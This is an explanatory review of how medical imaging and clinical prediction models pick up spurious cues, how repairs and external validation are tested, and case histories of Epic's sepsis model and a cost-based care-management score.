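Suppose the asthma term in a pneumonia model is −0.4 and a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 8%, or odds of 0.087. Setting the term to zero multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.49, and raises the predicted risk to 11.5%. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. The edit needs no new data or retraining.

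Zero is probably still too low, but the right value can't be estimated from the data, because they reflect the extra care asthmatics received. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose it. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining could be worse than editing the term, because other terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease, might then absorb part of the same misleading pattern.

### Where the comparisons disagree

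Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study is the broadest comparison of these methods. On all but one dataset, they gave each method 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the cue was usually a very strong predictor. They report the average of the four groups' accuracies, so rare groups count as much as common ones. A network that uses only the cue scores about 50% on this measure when the cue is equally strong in both classes.

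The table shows results for five of the nine datasets, where the methods that need cue labels received correct ones. The tissue pictures come from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In one version of the dataset, each class came almost entirely from one hospital, while in the other only one class did. The follicle pictures come from a toxicity test on rats, in which researchers count egg follicles at different stages. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the network used their size.

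| Task and cue | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty on v | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer tissue, colour (both classes) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer tissue, colour (one class) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
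| Follicle stage, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated counterexamples scored highest on six of the nine datasets. Their advantage was clearest when real counterexamples were very scarce, as expected, since the other methods can't add any. But Delzer and Bender both helped develop this method, and many of their scores are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the two papers are not independent confirmation. A teacher network trained on balanced data also helped the method. It failed completely on one version of the cancer task, and the researchers couldn't work out why because judging the altered tissue images takes an expert.

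Group DRO and projection improved the average on every dataset, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. The penalty on v could do much better, but it was sensitive to its settings. With imperfect cue labels, the penalty lowered the follicle score from 72.5% to 68.8%. Choosing good settings was hard because most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group.

Small differences in these scores mean little. For the cancer task with the cue in both classes, Delzer and Bender report 63.2% after retraining the last layer, while Bender and colleagues report 71.9% for the same method and starting accuracy.

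The studies' results seem to conflict most on whether balancing the data helps. Rebalancing was one of the best methods in Müller and Berens's benchmark, but retraining the last layer on balanced data did little in most of Delzer and Bender's tests. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Müller and Berens selected their X-rays from a collection of about 100,000 and trained the whole network, whereas Delzer and Bender usually had eight images per group and retrained only the last layer. On the follicles, where Delzer and Bender had 93 images per group, the last-layer method came second.

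The results for projection differ for another reason. Pahde and colleagues edited the network without retraining it, while Delzer and Bender retrained it after the edit. Retraining allowed the network to adapt, and its average accuracy never fell below the starting point.

None of these studies repaired a deployed model. Most of the cues were planted or artificially strengthened, and each experiment targeted one known cue. The follicle data are closest to ordinary use because the researchers did not alter the natural correlation. On those data, every method helped when the cue labels were correct.

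### Choosing a repair

A vendor with the training data should first label the cue and count the counterexamples. If there are hundreds or more, rebalancing the data and retraining the whole network is a sensible default. Adding distance correlation takes little extra effort and may help further. If full retraining is too expensive, the vendor can retrain only the last layer on a balanced set the network has not seen. If there are only a handful of counterexamples, the vendor should collect more, or generate them and have experts check the results. A vendor with a readable model can edit the faulty term in an afternoon, though agreeing on the new value may take longer.

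**A hospital that sees only the model's outputs** can't use most of these methods. It can crop the input or set a separate threshold for pictures with the cue. Surgical ink left the skin-cancer classifier's ranking of moles mostly intact, so a higher threshold for pictures with ink should remove many of the false alarms. The hospital would need enough confirmed cases with ink, including melanomas, to set that threshold safely. A separate threshold wouldn't work for the worst scale bar, which ruined the ranking. With a lower threshold for untreated collapsed lungs, the model would detect more cases but also raise more false alarms, because changing the threshold can't improve the ranking. The vendor would have to supply a better detector.

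**When the cue overlaps with real signal**, cropping and projection are risky because they can remove both. Pahde and colleagues give the example of skin tone, which a network may represent together with the colour patterns that indicate a melanoma. Counterexamples are safer, since the network can learn from them which part of the signal still predicts the disease when the cue doesn't. The follicle results give this some support, with generated counterexamples scoring 83.9% and last-layer retraining 82.7%, compared with 76.6% for projection. The gap may be partly bad luck, because another projection setting would have reached 81.1%, but it didn't stand out as the better choice on the validation images.

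Some overlaps also require a medical decision before any repair. Doctors have to decide, for example, how much age should influence each diagnosis. A developer who erases age information may improve the model's fairness scores but make it worse for patients whose age affects their risk.

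## Checking that the repair holds

Rerunning the model's original test after a repair may favor the unrepaired model, because the test data usually contain the same spurious cue. Kina and Petersen repaired a detector of collapsed lungs by recalibrating its scores separately for films with and without a chest drain. The AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on films where the drain matched the diagnosis, and rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on films where it didn't. A hospital that tested only on the matching films would conclude that the repair had made the detector much worse.

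A failed repair can also look like a success. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, the ordinary network, which relied on the patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs, scored 0.79 both on the standard test films and on films where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. Its score fell to 0.46 only on films where the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed. Adversarial training raised the score on the standard films to 0.83, but that network still dropped to 0.64 on the reversed films.

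### When a model takes up another cue

A model that can no longer use one cue may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with composite pictures of city cars and country cars. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other.

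They also found a cue in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where many training pictures of cartons had a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the share of cartons it recognised rose by 40 percentage points. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to stop a network from relying on texture, that share rose by 52 points, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark than the ordinary network did. But across all the pictures, the watermark raised its average probability of "carton" by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less.

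Developers often summarise a repair by the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. When there are two cues, that is usually the group where both mislead the model, so developers can't tell from this figure whether one cue has replaced the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues instead measure the drop in accuracy for each cue separately.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how many cues a medical image can contain. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Economics reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The labels came from diet surveys. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

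A knee doesn't show what a patient drinks, so the signal had to come from something that correlates with diet. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) lists race, gender, the city where the X-ray was taken and the model of the scanner. Networks could identify some of these very well. ZME Science gives figures of 98.7% for sex, 98.2% for the clinical site and 92.1% for race. Koback, Hill and colleagues had already found in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) that patients and their outcomes differed between the project's sites, so recognising the site could help a network predict an outcome.

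This doesn't prove that the networks used these factors to predict diet, as the researchers acknowledge in Health Imaging's report. Sex may explain a good part of the result for beer, since men tend to drink more of it than women.

The researchers then tried to remove known confounders, such as the site and the scanner's manufacturer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks learned other patterns instead. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, a confounder few people would think to remove.

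The knee study is an extreme case, though, because the images contained no direct evidence of diet. A network that lost one spurious pattern could only learn another, whereas a detector of collapsed lungs can learn to use the lungs instead. The study shows that removing the confounders on a list doesn't prove that a repair worked, but it doesn't show that repairs usually fail.

### A repair that works only at home

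A repair can also work on the developer's data and fail at another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each network was trained to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any finding. The suspected cues were age, race, sex, and sex and race together, which gave 16 pairings of a task with a cue. For each pairing, the researchers tried six training methods, including ordinary training, rebalancing, group DRO and adversarial training, with 12 settings each and three random starts per setting.

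The "fairness gap" is the difference between two groups of patients in how often a network misses illness. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial training could close the gap with little change in AUROC, so the repair seemed complete on data from the Boston hospital.

The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from Stanford, the NIH (which supplied two), Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 pairings, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere. It was a better predictor in the other eight, with a correlation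 of 0.98 for fluid and age. But a developer with data from only one hospital can't tell which kind of pairing it has. The results for race are less general, because Stanford's was the only outside collection with data on race.

Fairness often failed to carry over because a change of hospital affects some patients more than others. In the researchers' example, an ordinary network was trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Training that equalises error rates at one hospital doesn't guarantee that they will stay equal at the next.

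Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way for a developer to choose a network using only its own data. They kept the networks whose AUROC was close to the best ordinary network's, then tested eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and cue, comparing each rule's choice with the network that turned out to be fairest in that outside collection. Choosing the network whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's age, race or sex worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes such information, also gave the fairest results in the outside collections on average.

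The improvement may be modest. The researchers report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the better rule, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of the benefit. This one is far too small to come from 42 comparisons and was probably calculated from 1,000 random resamples of them. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes the adversarially trained networks as only slightly fairer at new hospitals than those trained with methods like group DRO.

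The rule is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that a network can encode age without relying on it, because the rule is a way to choose among candidates and doesn't assume that every network that encodes age misuses it. One possible explanation for its success is that the effects of age and other features cancel out among one hospital's patients but not among another's, and a network that encodes little about age has less to cancel. The rule is a poor choice where age or sex has a valid bearing on the diagnosis.

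### Testing the known cue again

The quickest check is to repeat the insertion test on the repaired model. The tester should also run the old model on the same edited images, because an edit that doesn't affect the old model can't show that the new one is better. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a way to validate the test itself. The researchers trained classifiers on data in which the cue predicted the label to three degrees, then used an image generator to add or remove the cue. If the test works, the edits should most affect the classifier whose training data had the strongest link between cue and label.

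Passing the test shows that the model no longer responds to this version of the cue on the test images. A model that gives every patient the same score would pass too, so the tester also has to measure sensitivity and specificity. If the developer used the same generator for the repair and the test, the model may have learned to ignore generated chest drains while still responding to real ones.

Hiding parts of the image can reveal some other cues, but not all. Using this kind of test, *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the networks' performance gave no sign of one. A network can also rely on the wrong feature within the correct part of the eye.

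The next check uses data in which the cue's link to the diagnosis is reversed. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, call such test data a "trap set" when the training data have the opposite link. A tester can build one by selecting mismatched images, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. If there are too few of these images, the tester can add the cue artificially. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes chest X-ray tests that put the symbol for a disease on all the positive films in one set and all the negative films in another. A model that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

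A model that passes the test on reversed data can rank patients correctly even when the cue points to the wrong answer. But an overcorrected model, which treats a drain as evidence against a collapsed lung, would do especially well on this test. The tester should therefore also score the model on films where the drain matches the diagnosis, and compare the two results. Kina and Petersen's repaired detector had an AUROC of 0.73 on both sets, which is a good sign because the scores match, although 0.73 is still mediocre.

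Mistakes in the cue labels can also distort the result. For one of their two collections, Kina and Petersen used a network to label the drains and kept only the films with the highest-confidence labels. This reduces labelling errors, but it probably also leaves few faint or partly hidden drains in the test.

A reversed test also can't cover a cue that nobody has labelled. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artifacts, including ink, rulers and hair, in 2,594 skin pictures, and found that each correlated only modestly with cancer. Yet networks still had an AUROC of 0.71 when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. When the researchers replaced the background with the average of the training pictures, the AUROC fell to 0.60. So about half of the networks' advantage over guessing came from the background. The researchers think the networks more likely used cues that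 are hard for people to see, such as slight differences in equipment, than many weak cues combined.

### Other hospitals and a silent run

The next step is external validation, which tests the repaired model at new sites, with patients and equipment that played no part in the repair. Good results show that the model works there too, but they can be misleading if the new sites share the old cue. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) also describes this problem for ordinary photographs.

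The tester should therefore choose sites where the cue has a different link to the diagnosis. A skin-cancer classifier repaired to ignore ink could be tested at a clinic that marks nearly every mole before photographing it and at one that marks none. The tester should also report results separately for each group of patients, because Yang and colleagues found that a model can keep a good overall AUROC at a new hospital but lose its fairness. Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT News that hospitals should thoroughly test any outside model on their own data.

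The hospital can then run the model on live cases without showing its answers to staff, which is called a silent trial or shadow mode. *The silent trial* (2022) describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the proportion of blockages on each side, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

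A successful silent run shows that the model works with the hospital's current patients, scanners and software, but not how doctors will respond to its answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service that hid the system's output from clinicians. This protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but the run therefore couldn't measure that bias.

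Missing diagnoses are another problem. Doctors rarely remove moles that look harmless, so the laboratory rarely confirms that they are benign. If the hospital counts only confirmed cases, it will measure specificity mostly on moles that worried somebody, and these are probably harder for the classifier too. Following up a random sample of the patients whose moles were not removed would help.

### How many cases the test needs

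A silent run should last until it has collected enough cases with the cue. Suppose a repaired skin-cancer classifier has a specificity of 84% on moles without ink, and a clinic wants to know whether ink still lowers it by 10 percentage points. If the clinic compares two separate groups of benign moles, one with ink and one without, a standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

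Here p₁ is the specificity without ink and p₂ the specificity with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.74, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01 = 256.2. The clinic therefore needs 257 benign moles in each group.

The next table repeats the calculation for other falls. The last column uses the earlier example of a clinic where 900 of 1,000 moles are benign and 20% of those have ink.

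| Fall in specificity (percentage points) | Benign moles needed in each group | Extra false alarms per 1,000 moles |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 (ink's effect in the Heidelberg study) | 21 | 69 |
| 20 | 72 | 36 |
| 10 | 257 | 18 |
| 5 | 942 | 9 |

A small test can reveal the original fault but fail to show that a repair is only partial. Kina and Petersen's test sets had 100 films each, or 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. With groups that small and a starting specificity of 84%, a test can reliably detect only a fall of about 35 percentage points or more.

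To find 257 benign moles with ink, the example clinic would need to photograph about 1,400 moles. It would need only about 1,000 if it used all its unmarked benign moles for the comparison. Even then, it would need more than 11,000 if only 1.5% of benign moles had ink. Missed melanomas take longer to measure because melanomas are rarer. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% requires 138 melanomas with ink. The clinic sees only 20 of these per 1,000 moles, so it would need to photograph almost 7,000 moles.

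Photographing the same moles before and after marking them requires far fewer moles. If ink caused new false alarms on 12% of benign moles and removed existing ones on 2%, the net fall would again be 10 points, but the paired comparison would need only 108 moles. A clinic could do this in a separate study before the silent run.

Specificity may have fallen even if the test finds no significant fall. If the classifier had a specificity of 84% in both groups of 257 moles, the 95% confidence interval would still include a fall of about six percentage points. In the example clinic, that would mean about 11 extra false alarms per 1,000 moles. The clinic should decide before the test how large a fall it can accept, and pass the model only if the interval excludes any larger fall.

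### Monitoring after release

Even a thorough test before release can't cover later changes in patients, equipment or habits. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring a model's performance, overall and by group, together with patients' outcomes. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, also recommends tracking scanner changes, failures and the model's version.

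Stable results suggest that nothing large has gone wrong since release. But the average can stay stable while results for a small group get worse, and a missed melanoma may not be found for months, perhaps at another hospital. The model can also affect the data used to judge it. If an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct alarm may look false in the records.

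A clinic can get an earlier warning by monitoring the cue. Each month, it could check a sample of photographs for ink and compare how often the classifier flags moles with and without it. Neither step requires a confirmed diagnosis. A sudden change would be a good reason to repeat the insertion test, though it would not prove that the repair had failed, since doctors may have started marking different moles. The clinic should also repeat the test after every software update, because retraining can make the classifier rely on ink again.

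Somebody has to be responsible for this work and have the authority to switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee clinical AI, found repeated calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire models in routine practice.

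## Replacing a model already in use

A manufacturer can respond to a finding by building a new version of its model, but patients remain exposed to the fault until customers switch. Two American healthcare products show how long switching can take. One is the health-records company Epic Systems' alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other is a score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

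### A sepsis alert that read doctors' orders

Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, based on vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

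The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good predictor of sepsis. But an alert that depends on the order gives the doctor who placed it no new information. The order is therefore a spurious cue for an early warning, much like the portable X-ray machine in the pneumonia example.

The label had a similar fault. Epic took its sepsis cases from hospital billing codes and dated the onset of each case to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Deleting antibiotic orders from the inputs would not have fixed this, because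 training on the same label would still have rewarded the model for using any other sign that a doctor was worried.

### Michigan switches the alerts off

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses were saying there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. They think the share rose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

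The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI decided to switch the model off, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which made the alerts unreliable. The committee therefore acted because of the large number of alerts, not because of a finding about antibiotic orders. It could act quickly because nurses had a way to complain and the committee had the authority to switch the model off.

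### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

Michigan's researchers published the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model in June 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues). They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies, rather than billing codes alone, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

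At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these, about 12%, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. The most useful alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183 of these, or one for every 38 patients flagged. These 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, though Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports them as 7% of the patients whose antibiotics were late.

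Epic disputed the study, telling MedCity News that the researchers had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). It also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and it cited a University of Colorado Health preprint in which the model beat the health system's existing warning score. In September, Epic (2021) publicised a study that linked its alerts to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

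The argument about fine-tuning doesn't explain the low AUROC, because version 1 had fixed weights and a hospital could mainly adjust the alert threshold, which doesn't affect the AUROC. The disagreement about labels is more serious. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. So part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the two sides wanting the model to predict different things.

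Epic was open about the formula. Version 1 was a logistic regression, the same kind of readable model that the pneumonia team chose in the 1990s, so any customer could have seen that it used antibiotic orders. But an administrator would still have had to recognise that as a problem and test how much it mattered.

### Version 2

In September 2021, the health news site STAT reported that the model's choice of variables, antibiotics among them, might explain its failures. A year later STAT obtained company documents describing a new version, which it summarised in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The main changes were these:

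| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression with fixed weights | Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes, with onset when a clinician intervened | Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition |
| Training data | Pooled data from three health systems | The hospital's own data, before clinical use |
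| Antibiotic orders | An input | Less reliance on them |

It is hard to tell how much the criticism caused these changes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. If so, the Michigan paper can't have started the project, because it came out four months after work began. But the paper and STAT's reporting both appeared well before the release, and the changes closely match the criticisms. STAT (2022) presents the overhaul as following its own investigations, while Epic described it as an ordinary improvement. The criticism probably influenced the design or the schedule, though the dates fit either account.

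Epic also told Becker's that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. This is consistent with the model's training data, which dates from 2013 to 2015, but the Sepsis-3 definition was published in 2016, two years before the model's release.

The new version may still rely partly on the cue. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication administration among the new version's inputs, so a dose of antibiotics may still affect the score. The new label also depends on what doctors do. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count a patient as infected only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so they label a patient whose sepsis nobody treated as a non-case.

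### Accuracy before treatment began

The most detailed evidence about version 1's reliance on doctors' suspicion came after it had been replaced. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (February 2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues analysed 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

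| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row looks good, but it includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. The middle row shows the usual test of an early warning. It also overstates the model's performance, because in about 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Before any order was placed, the model did no better than guessing.

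Early in a stay, a patient's record contains less information of every kind, so this is not an insertion test. To allow for the missing information, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that fall might have happened without the cue. The rest is reasonable evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' behaviour.

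The evidence is weaker for antibiotic orders in particular. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures made the most difference. Scores from before a culture order had an AUROC of 0.53. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Anyone with the formula could have tested the claim about antibiotic orders by deleting those orders from the records and recalculating the scores.

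By then Epic could reply that such studies concerned an old product. When another study of data from 2019 and 2020 criticised the model in August 2023, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had released an update the previous autumn. It said that hospitals using the update had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. The reply was fair, since the study's data predated the update, but the criticism still mattered for patients at hospitals running version 1.

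### What the 2026 tests found

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had trained version 2 on its own past patients and then used it for live alerts, while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. The researchers also moved the time cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, as Kamran and colleagues had done. The last column gives the positive predictive value at a threshold that catches 60% of cases.

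| Health system | Start of test | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | November 2024 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | August 2023 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | August 2024 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | October 2023 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7 to 14% on the same encounters. Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted, so most of its accuracy doesn't come from the clinicians' orders.

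Nurses may notice less improvement than they would expect from the AUROC. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with about 12% in the 2021 study of version 1. Version 2 caught 60% of cases, compared with 33% for version 1, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

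The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If we count those patients as missed, version 2 caught about 42% of the cases there.

Live alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

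Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, between March and August 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

The result for cultures and antibiotics is less reassuring than it looks, because excluding scores from after those orders could change very little. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the culture or the antibiotics, and they had already excluded scores from after onset.

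The fall to 0.75 is probably less alarming than it looks. Wong, Currey and colleagues also used the first lactate order as a cut-off and found a fall of at most 0.02 at any site. The two studies seem to differ in which patients they compared. Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off for patients with sepsis and kept cases without an order in the analysis. Dutta and colleagues filtered the scores, which may have left mostly patients who had a lactate test at some point. Those patients tend to be sicker, so it is harder to tell which of them will develop sepsis.

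The area under the precision-recall curve also supports this explanation. It is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases, and like the positive predictive value, it rises with prevalence. In Dutta and colleagues' lactate analysis, it rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell, which suggests that sepsis was much more common among the patients who remained. Patients in the most urgent triage category show a similar pattern without any lactate cut-off. Of these patients, 18% had sepsis, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.34 and the AUROC 0.74.

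The 0.75 suggests that version 2 is only moderately good at ranking patients who are already sick enough to worry a doctor, and these are the patients for whom a hospital most needs help. It doesn't show that the model relies on lactate orders.

Measured performance also depends on how researchers count scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score before onset, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Staff see the scores one at a time, so the higher figure probably overstates how useful a single alert is.

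### Who switched to version 2

Epic's counts show that many customers kept version 1. The 2021 count comes from a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, and the later counts come from Dutta and colleagues and from Wong, Currey and colleagues.

| Date | Organisations using version 1 | Organisations using version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 170 | Not yet released |
| May 2025 | 125 | 78 |
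| August 2025 | More than 100 | 95, with 731 hospitals |

Three years after version 2 was released, more organisations were still using version 1 than version 2. The figures don't show how many of version 1's former users replaced it and how many stopped using it without a replacement. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the alerts off.

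A hospital committee at Michigan paused version 1's alerts in 2020, and Michigan's researchers showed in 2021 that the model performed poorly there. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four of their sites, including Michigan, used version 1 for live alerts until they installed version 2. Michigan must therefore have turned version 1 back on at some point, and it didn't install the replacement until about November 2024.

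Old versions also make the evidence harder to interpret. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic objected that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The average is a poor guide to version 2 but still relevant to any hospital that hasn't switched.

### A care-management score that predicted cost

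In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. News reports identified its developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

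The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a poor proxy label for illness because American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The model did not use race as an input, but it learned the difference in spending through the label.

The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital, from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of its cost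 predictions would not have revealed the problem.

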